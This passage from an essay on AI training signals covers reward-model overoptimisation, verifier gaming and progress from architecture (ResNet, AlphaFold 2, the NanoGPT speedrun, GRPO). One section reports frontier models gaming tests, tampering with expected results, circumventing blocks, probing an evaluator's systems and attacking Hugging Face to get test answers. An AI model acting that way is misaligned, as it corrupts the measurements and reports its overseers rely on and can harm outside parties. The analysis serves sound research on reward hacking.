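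The simulation also leaves out human error, because its gold model was correct by definition. Human judges sometimes pick an answer that only looks right. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

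Later work found the same pattern in some newer methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI had then used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

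In 2024, Karpathy argued that training on human feedback was barely reinforcement learning. In Go, the reward is winning, and a program can keep training on it for as long as someone pays for the computers. A reward model captures only what tends to look good to the people who compare answers, and a language model soon learns to exploit it, so laboratories have to stop training early. Karpathy thought nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with a real objective on open-ended language tasks, because it is hard to define winning for a summary or a joke. Gao and colleagues' results support the point about stopping early, but they also show that training can continue for longer with a better reward model.

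Preference comparisons are evidence against the thesis that the successful training signals were the ones that resisted gaming. They are easy to game, yet training on them made InstructGPT much better at following instructions. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that a signal's resistance to gaming limits how long a laboratory can usefully optimise against it. This explains why training on human feedback was a short stage, but not why such a short stage was worthwhile.

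### Verifiers in theory

A reward model's main weakness is that it has to predict what a person would think of an answer. A verifier avoids this because it is a program that checks the answer itself. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main reason is that a network learns faster when checks are quick, plentiful and accurate, because it can take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

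Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Reading a program to decide whether it is correct is tedious, but with a good set of test cases a computer can check it in seconds. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Other tasks are hard to prepare for in this way. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but it may take years to find out whether it is good for people.

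How easily a model can game a verifier depends on how much the verifier leaves out. Wei's example of a nearly ideal task is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on this problem by proposing solutions and checking them. The checker calculates exactly what the mathematician wants to know, so there is little to exploit. A test suite leaves out more, because a bad program may pass on the tested inputs and fail on others. An answer key accepts a correct answer that follows from faulty reasoning. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and the statement may not express what its author meant. A checker that rarely errs on ordinary attempts can still fail in training, because the optimizer will reinforce any unusual attempt that gets past it.

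Hard problems are the most exposed to gaming because correct solutions are rarer, so exploits make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem pass by exploiting the test. If another 10% pass by solving the problem, exploits make up about 9% of the rewarded attempts. If only 0.1% pass by solving it, exploits make up about 91%. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but on the harder problem the model learns mostly from exploits.

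Suppose training makes every rewarded attempt more probable by the same factor, until all attempts pass. Honest solutions rise from 10% of attempts to 91% on the easier problem, and from 0.1% to 9% on the harder one. The model now solves the harder problem honestly 90 times as often, but its measured success rate is 100%, and 91% of those passing attempts are exploits. Real training could be worse, because a single exploit may work on thousands of problems and be reinforced on all of them, while an honest solution to one problem may help little with the next.

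In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward, the one used in training, is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the first has a higher expected proxy reward and the second has a higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can't reduce the expected true reward.

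One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans a given room. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9, but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

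Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a change of policy can raise a proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and random policies can shift those frequencies by tiny amounts in any direction. If two reward functions weigh the frequencies differently, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other. So over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no such change exists, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The problem remains even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for any finite set of policies, there is always some useful proxy that is unhackable and still differs from the true reward. A language model chooses its words at random,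 with probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the result about infinite sets is more relevant, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover the limited range of policies that one network can represent.

Taken literally, this definition means that almost no verifier is "non-gameable". But it is very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the model would never come across the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They note that a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, but that this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to discover one. They advise limiting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

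*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more leniently. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By this standard, the hard problem in the calculation above involves no hacking, since honest solutions became more common. The same is true of a model that has drifted somewhat past the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. The lenient definition is more relevant to explaining progress because it depends on whether training did any good, but the strict one is a better guide to whether anyone can trust the score.

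### How often frontier models game tests

Most published rates of cheating come from evaluations, in which models get no reward for a high score. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, argues in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that these rates are still evidence about training. It thinks models learned to cheat on training tasks that rewarded it and now cheat on similar tasks.

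In METR's tests, an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the difference may come from the model's access to the full scoring program in the research tasks, from their greater difficulty, or from the different software used to run the model. Ignorance of what users wanted doesn't explain the gaming, since o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether one such plan fitted the user's intention. Instructions against gaming also had little effect on the one task where METR's results compare them. o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 70% when told not to reward hack, though each figure comes from only 20 runs.

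Models differed widely in how often they exploited tasks in other benchmarks. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. The two Claude models also solved 86% and 89% of the tasks, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, so a model can become good at these tasks without exploiting them. However, a rate of 0% on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave on others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with deliberate loopholes and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict its tendency to exploit another. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, attempted to game an early version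 of a difficult programming benchmark in about 80% of its attempts.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model broke the rules some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as minimum figures because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, so a model could succeed only through an exploit. The model working on it persisted until it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

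Long tasks show a similar problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of the underlying METR study, puts the share at 16% or more for tasks of at least eight hours. Rogero also describes an audit in which the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

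Such cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if METR discarded those runs. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of its rivals.

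Rogero's review finds mixed evidence on whether models exploit tests more as they improve. Cursor found that more capable models generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Claude models, while on SpecBench more capable models exploited tests less. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that training methods matter as well as ability. Rogero also reports results from Thaman that link reinforcement learning to higher rates of cheating and show that some models that don't cheat on standard tasks begin to do so on harder versions. This pattern fits the balance between ability and problem difficulty better than it fits ability alone, because a stronger model solves more problems honestly but also gets harder ones to train on.

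These figures are strong evidence that verifiers can be gamed, but they don't show that gaming made verifiers useless as training signals. In several of the evaluations, including AISI's, models gamed or tried to game the test in only a minority of runs. Still, because of gaming, a rise in a benchmark score after training against verifiers may exaggerate the gain in ability, especially on long and difficult tasks. Karpathy distrusts benchmarks for a related reason. Most benchmarks are verifiable, so laboratories can game them by building very similar training environments. A model can then do very well on the benchmark without being equally good at other work, even if it solved every training problem honestly.

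### How long a signal has to hold

Defenders of the thesis can reply that a signal only has to resist gaming long enough for the model to learn something useful. The gains before the peak in the curves of Gao and colleagues were real, and a laboratory can keep them by stopping there. On this view, verifiers differ from preference comparisons in degree, by letting training run longer before gaming outweighs learning. This is also the most charitable reading of Karpathy's "non-gameable", since his argument depends only on how long laboratories can keep optimising.

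When a model does find a loophole, the laboratory can fix the verifier and carry on. METR recommends this, and prefers repairing the scoring program to punishing the model, because punishment may teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated repairs might achieve for reward models. If a laboratory collects new comparisons and trains a new reward model k times along the way, and α and β stay the same in each round, the gold score after a total distance d becomes

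R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The formula implies that the peak comes k times as far out and is k times as high, so ten rounds would yield ten times the best gain from one. That is surely too optimistic for large k, since a model would run out of things to improve, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some limit. Still, the formula shows that a gameable signal can support a lot of progress if someone keeps renewing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some theoretical support by proving, under its own assumptions, that a proxy reward corrected by feedback is not hackable in the lenient sense, so optimising it can't leave the true reward lower than at the start.

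There is some evidence that repairs work for verifiers as well. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines coding agents in an environment the team had made harder to exploit. Agents solved about 60% of the tasks overall, but only 52% when they had fitted their code too closely to the visible tests and 47% when they had tampered with the tests' expected results. The lower success rates with these shortcuts don't prove that the repairs worked, because an agent is more likely to try a shortcut when it is already stuck. The team also added a monitor that checks how an agent reached its result, since tests check only the finished code. According to Rogero, penalising suspicious behaviour in this way reduced gaming without eliminating it.

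Developers also have to keep making repairs, because models find new exploits. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked some of the routes by which agents could look up answers, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. In 2026, OpenAI found that models in training had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months. It withdrew their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get answers to a test. A laboratory may stay ahead for a while, but each repair fixes only the exploits people have noticed, and the rest are by definition harder to find.

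The reply also makes the thesis impossible to disprove if a signal counts as resistant whenever it lasted long enough to be useful, because every successful signal would then be resistant. To test the thesis, researchers would have to measure resistance before they know how much a signal helped. For example, they could train the same model against several equally fast versions of a test suite with different numbers of loopholes, then compare the results on problems that people have checked carefully. The experiment with reward models of different sizes comes close to this for preferences, except that the larger ones were more accurate in every way.

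Repairing a verifier can reasonably count as progress in the training signal, since the model then learns from better information about its work. But like cleaning a corpus, it improves a signal already in use, so the resulting gains are weak evidence that each leap needs a new kind of signal.

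## Progress on a fixed training signal

In some of the best-documented advances since 2012, including image recognition, protein structure prediction and the training of small language models, results improved sharply while the data and the objective stayed nearly the same. This doesn't fit the view that leaps in capability need new training signals, which implies that results should level off once researchers have learned to use an existing signal well. In Go the signal did change, but DeepMind measured the effect of the new architecture separately.

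### ImageNet after AlexNet

Researchers in the ImageNet contest trained on the same labelled photographs each year. The leading entries used more and more layers, until extra layers began to make networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, call this the degradation problem. Their plain 18-layer convolutional network mislabelled 27.9% of held-out pictures, and a similar 34-layer network mislabelled 28.5%. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because the deeper network also made more mistakes on its training pictures.

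This is odd, since a 34-layer network should be able to do anything an 18-layer one can. It could copy the 18 layers and have the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but the optimizer didn't find such a solution, even with three times as many training steps.

He and colleagues solved the problem with residual connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers in the block compute, the output is

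y = F(x) + x.

A residual connection adds a block's input to the output of its layers, F. When the block has nothing useful to add, the optimizer only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than teaching several layers to reproduce their input exactly. The connections have no parameters and need almost no compute. They cut the 34-layer network's error from 28.5% to 25.0%, but left the 18-layer network's error at 27.9%. The images, labels, objective and number of parameters were the same with and without the connections, so the 3.5-point gain came from architecture alone.

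Residual connections also made much deeper networks practical. A 152-layer network lowered the error to 21.4% while using fewer operations per picture than the VGG networks of 2014, which had 16 or 19 layers. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 3.57% of the test pictures, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet a year earlier.

One of the team's experiments does support Morris's idea that a dataset limits what any network can learn from it. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training pictures, a 110-layer residual network had an error of 6.43% on new pictures. A 1,202-layer network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but its error on new pictures was 7.93%. The team attributed this to overfitting, though they thought stronger safeguards against it might help.

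In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known network designs on ImageNet and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient over the same period. EfficientNet needed half as many operations for each pass through the images, but the larger saving came from learning far more from the same labelled images on each pass, which cut the number of passes from 90 to about 4.

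The figure of 44 depends on how the gain is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Hernandez and Brown credit the overall gain mainly to architectural changes, including residual connections, sparser connections between layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. They also credit a better choice of network size. But they ran only a few ablations, so they can't say how much each change contributed.

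Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that the result depends on the chosen target. An easy target makes algorithms look less important, because old networks can reach it with a little more compute. They estimate that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with 6.7 months for 80% and 0.7 months for 88%. The choice of target therefore matters most near the limit of what the best networks can do.

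They instead fitted a formula to the published results of more than 100 networks. It treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data. Apart from a constant, effective compute is

0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

These coefficients imply that a year of better algorithms helped about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8, which is equivalent to doubling it every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on resampled data and estimated a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

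To divide the credit for one network's improvement over another, they used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes might have happened. Suppose an old network scores 60, a better algorithm alone would raise it to 66, more compute alone would raise it to 64, and both together would raise it to 76. If the algorithm comes first, it gets credit for 6 points, and if it comes second, it gets 12. Its Shapley value is the average, 9 points, which leaves 7 for compute. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average over.

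| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network | 65% | 35% | None added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101, a later residual network, to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of progress over the whole period to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The small share for data counts against the view that data explain most progress, although data mattered more in the later comparisons. We can't learn much about new kinds of signal from the table, because the formula measures data only by the number of images. The formula also measures algorithms by calendar year, so the algorithms column includes architecture along with optimizers, software and anything else that improved over time.

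### Old networks with new training recipes

When researchers introduce a new architecture, they usually train it with the latest methods and compare it with older results. Some of the apparent gain from architecture then comes from better training. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the 2015 ResNet-50 on ImageNet with newer techniques, without changing its architecture. Its accuracy rose from 75.3% with the original training method to 80.4%.

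The new recipe used a different optimizer, distorted the training images more heavily, and sometimes blended two images into one and trained the network to recognise both. It also made 600 passes through the data instead of 90, so part of the gain came from more compute. However, a version that used less compute reached 78.1% with 100 passes over images with about half as many pixels. ResNet-152, a network three times as deep, had scored 78.3% with an older recipe.

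Training two architectures the same way may not give a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a newer vision transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 scored 79.9% to DeiT-S's 79.6% when both used a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but 79.2% to 80.4% when both used one tuned for DeiT-S. If each uses its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point, much less than the five points ResNet-50 gained from retraining. DeiT-S also scored higher on a second set of test images under both recipes, though by only 0.2 points under the one tuned for ResNet-50.

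*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) changed the training of a convolutional network and also modified its design step by step to resemble a vision transformer, but without attention. The result, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and in how it improved with scale.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers gain an advantage over convolutional networks once datasets are very large. The Google DeepMind team pretrained NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled pictures, then trained it further on ImageNet. The largest version reached 90.4% accuracy after about 110,000 hours of pretraining on Google's TPU chips. The team estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have needed 120,000 hours on the same chips. The best NFNet trained without the additional pictures had scored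 86.8%.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for a "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complicated functions and trains stably. That condition leaves a large role for architecture. A plain 34-layer network trained poorly in tests by He and colleagues, and adding residual connections fixed the problem. The evidence from images suggests that architecture matters a great deal until a design trains reliably at scale, and much less among designs that already do.

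### Architecture and self-play in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a good example of progress from a new training signal. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but this one started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that looks at a position and estimates v, the likely result, and p, the probability of choosing each move. A search then looks ahead from the position and produces better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

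(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

with the sum taken over possible moves. The first term teaches the network to predict who will win, and the second teaches it to choose the moves that the search preferred.

To compare this signal with human examples, the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate expert moves. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. This supports the signal thesis, because only the source of the training signal differed.

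They also ran the opposite experiment. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used two ordinary convolutional networks, one to choose moves and the other to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network for both jobs. They trained all four combinations of these design choices (convolutional or residual, separate or combined) on one fixed set of self-play games, with the same loss. They measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

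In tests of AlphaGo Zero's design, switching to a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. Part of the second gain came from speed, because a single network takes less time to run and each player had only five seconds per move. The training games also came from AlphaGo Zero, which may have favoured its own design. Still, the total gain of about 1,200 points is nearly as large as the gap between AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, and the final AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185.

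We can't subtract 1,200 from that gap and credit the rest to self-play, because the two improvements interact. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the next network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Lee had also learned from self-play results, although its training began with human games. AlphaGo Master combined AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm with human games and some hand-designed inputs, and its rating was 4,858. Most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee was therefore possible without giving up human data.

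### AlphaFold 2

Biologists want to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on newly solved structures that the entrants haven't seen. DeepMind won in 2018 with AlphaFold and again in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. Both learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists have determined by experiment.

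*Before and after AlphaFold2* describes the first AlphaFold as a convolutional network that predicted distances between amino acids, followed by a separate procedure that found a shape to fit them. Its summed score in 2018 was 68.3, and the runner-up's was 48.2. In 2020, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1. Scores from different contests aren't directly comparable, but the winner's score rose from about 1.4 times the runner-up's to about 2.6 times.

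Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. That error is smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. In most cases, AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as an experiment.

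The team had replaced the old design completely. The first part of the new network uses attention to exchange information between a table of related proteins from other organisms and a table describing each pair of amino acids. Some of its operations work on triangles of amino acids, because the three distances between them have to be consistent to fit in real space. A second part places the amino acids in three dimensions, and the network then feeds its answer back into itself several times to refine it.

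In ablations, Jumper and colleagues tested altered versions of the system on 87 protein sections from CASP and 2,261 other protein chains. *Starting at Go*, a review of the work, concludes that many mechanisms contributed and that their effects largely add up to the total improvement. For example, the network could produce accurate structures using either of two operations on triangles, but it did better with both. The improvement therefore came from a combination of design changes rather than a single fix like the one that made deep image networks trainable.

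However, the training signal also changed somewhat. After training one network on the archive, the team used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on the most confident predictions and the experimental structures. This self-distillation improved accuracy considerably. The predictions added no experimental results, but the sequences were extra data. AlphaFold 2 also had additional training objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of the table of related proteins.

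The archive had also grown since 2018, and training on more structures helps. *Deducing high-accuracy protein contact-maps from a triplet of coevolutionary matrices* reports that when researchers retrained an older network on a larger collection gathered after the 2018 contest, the precision of its most confident predictions about which amino acids touch rose by 9.2%, to 76.2%.

Even so, Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's new architecture could reach high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone, without self-distillation. This makes AlphaFold 2 the strongest case against the claim that every major advance needs a new kind of training signal. It also fits poorly with Sutton's bitter lesson, because the researchers built knowledge of physics and biology into the network.

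### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text called FineWeb. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) set the starting time of 45 minutes in 2024. Since the text, objective and chips stay the same, any improvement has to come from the model recipe or from software that uses the chips better.

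*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. The table gives the product of the gains for each type as the time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8.

| Type of change | Combined speed-up | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.15× | Extra connections that skip layers, a simpler activation function |
| Optimizer | 1.41× | Muon, a new optimizer, and later refinements to it |
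| Systems | 1.33× | Sharing work between chips, lower-precision numbers, newer software |
| Mixed | 1.43× | A tuned learning rate and a new way to encode word positions, introduced together |

Architecture accounts for the largest share, although the categories are rough. One record classed as architecture also changed the model's initial parameters, and another also adjusted the optimizer's settings.

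METR (2026) found that the middle records came mostly from changes to attention and to how work was divided between chips, and the later ones increasingly from changes to optimizers and kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's analysis, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. METR estimates that they made training 31 times faster in total. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Much of the progress therefore came from combining methods researchers already knew.

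*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive, which uses AI for AI research, had cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. Training was by then 35 times faster than at the start, but progress had slowed from a 15-fold improvement in the first eight months or so to a further 2.3-fold in the next 17 months.

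AI systems have contributed mostly small improvements. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting kernels. In a separate competition that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that coding agents needed about 10,000 runs to reduce training steps from 2,990 to 2,930.

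The speedrun is a clean but narrow test of progress with a fixed training signal. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that the speedrun can't detect gains that depend on scale, and that some entries exploit details of the benchmark. A technique that saves time on a model with 124 million parameters may also do nothing for one a thousand times larger.

Many recent improvements to nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots, came from the speedrun. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that nanochat can match GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests for $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. But the chips and the corpus also changed, so the 600-fold saving doesn't measure the effect of the model recipe alone.

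### From fixed benchmarks to frontier models

These cases show that large advances can happen without a new training signal. They are less useful for judging how much new signals contribute in general, because the ImageNet contest and the speedrun hold the data fixed, so improvements can only come from architecture, optimizers, software and compute. A competition that fixed the architecture and let entrants choose the data would have the opposite bias.

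The kind of progress also differs between cases. The speedrun cut the time needed to train a model to an existing level of ability, and its fastest model predicts text about as well as the slow one from 2024. The residual networks became much more accurate, but still sorted pictures into the same thousand categories. AlphaFold 2's gain in accuracy also opened up new uses, because predictions close to experimental accuracy can be used in ways that rough ones can't. No model in these cases learned to do a task that its training signal didn't already describe.

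There is good evidence that some of the methods carry over to larger and more general models. Residual connections spread from image recognition to AlphaGo Zero, and the transformer has used them since 2017. Muon began in the speedrun, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2, a very large language model. Any laboratory that pretrains on text can benefit from such methods, since small and large models learn from the same signal, the next word.

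The argument is harder to extend to reasoning. A photograph's label and a protein's measured structure are the answers the network should give, so better architectures and optimizers can keep reducing error. Web text contains many finished proofs and programs, but much less of the trial and error that produced them. A better architecture might learn more from the finished versions, but none of these experiments tests whether it could learn to reason as well as a model trained with verifiers.

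## Progress from a new signal on the same model

Laboratories have also run the opposite experiment, training a pretrained network further on a new kind of signal. The architecture and the pretraining corpus stay the same, so neither can explain why the later model does better. The most direct evidence for the signal thesis comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using human preferences, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from its V3 base model using verifiers.

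### InstructGPT and human preferences

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) describes three steps for training it to follow instructions. First, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written to prompts. Next, OpenAI trained a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

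People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On this measure, the new training improved answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did. Some of the improvement came from the written examples, which the model learned to imitate before it learned from any rankings.

However, people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable, because they choose partly by tone, length and layout, and by whether the model did what they asked. The small InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at giving people what they wanted, but it didn't necessarily know more or solve harder problems. This fits Davidson and colleagues' estimates, in which InstructGPT's huge gain in following instructions did not extend to many other benchmarks.

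*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in the last stage of training R1, a more readable version of R1-Zero. This stage added reward models trained on ranked answers. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, though its rating in programming contests improved more.

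### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and GRPO

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. The company had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It then skipped the usual step of training the model to imitate worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly. The model had to write out its reasoning and then a final answer. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on hidden tests. The model also got a reward for using the required format, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

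DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. The model writes a group of answers, say 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward r. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage A, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

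If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The optimizer then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Let ρ be an answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The optimizer maximises the average, over the group, of

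min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a right answer more than 20% more probable in one round adds nothing to the objective, which stops a single batch from changing the model too much. D is the KL divergence between the model and an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that copy. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

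PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also trains a second network to predict the reward. After Guo and colleagues carefully tuned PPO, it did nearly as well as GRPO in a test on mathematics problems. GRPO saved memory and compute, but the verifier seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The first preprint, in January, gave a final figure of 71.0% on the same measure, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

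The starting figure of 15.6% may make the improvement look too large, because a base model hasn't yet learned to answer questions in the expected way. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base with conventional further training, is a fairer comparison.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% |
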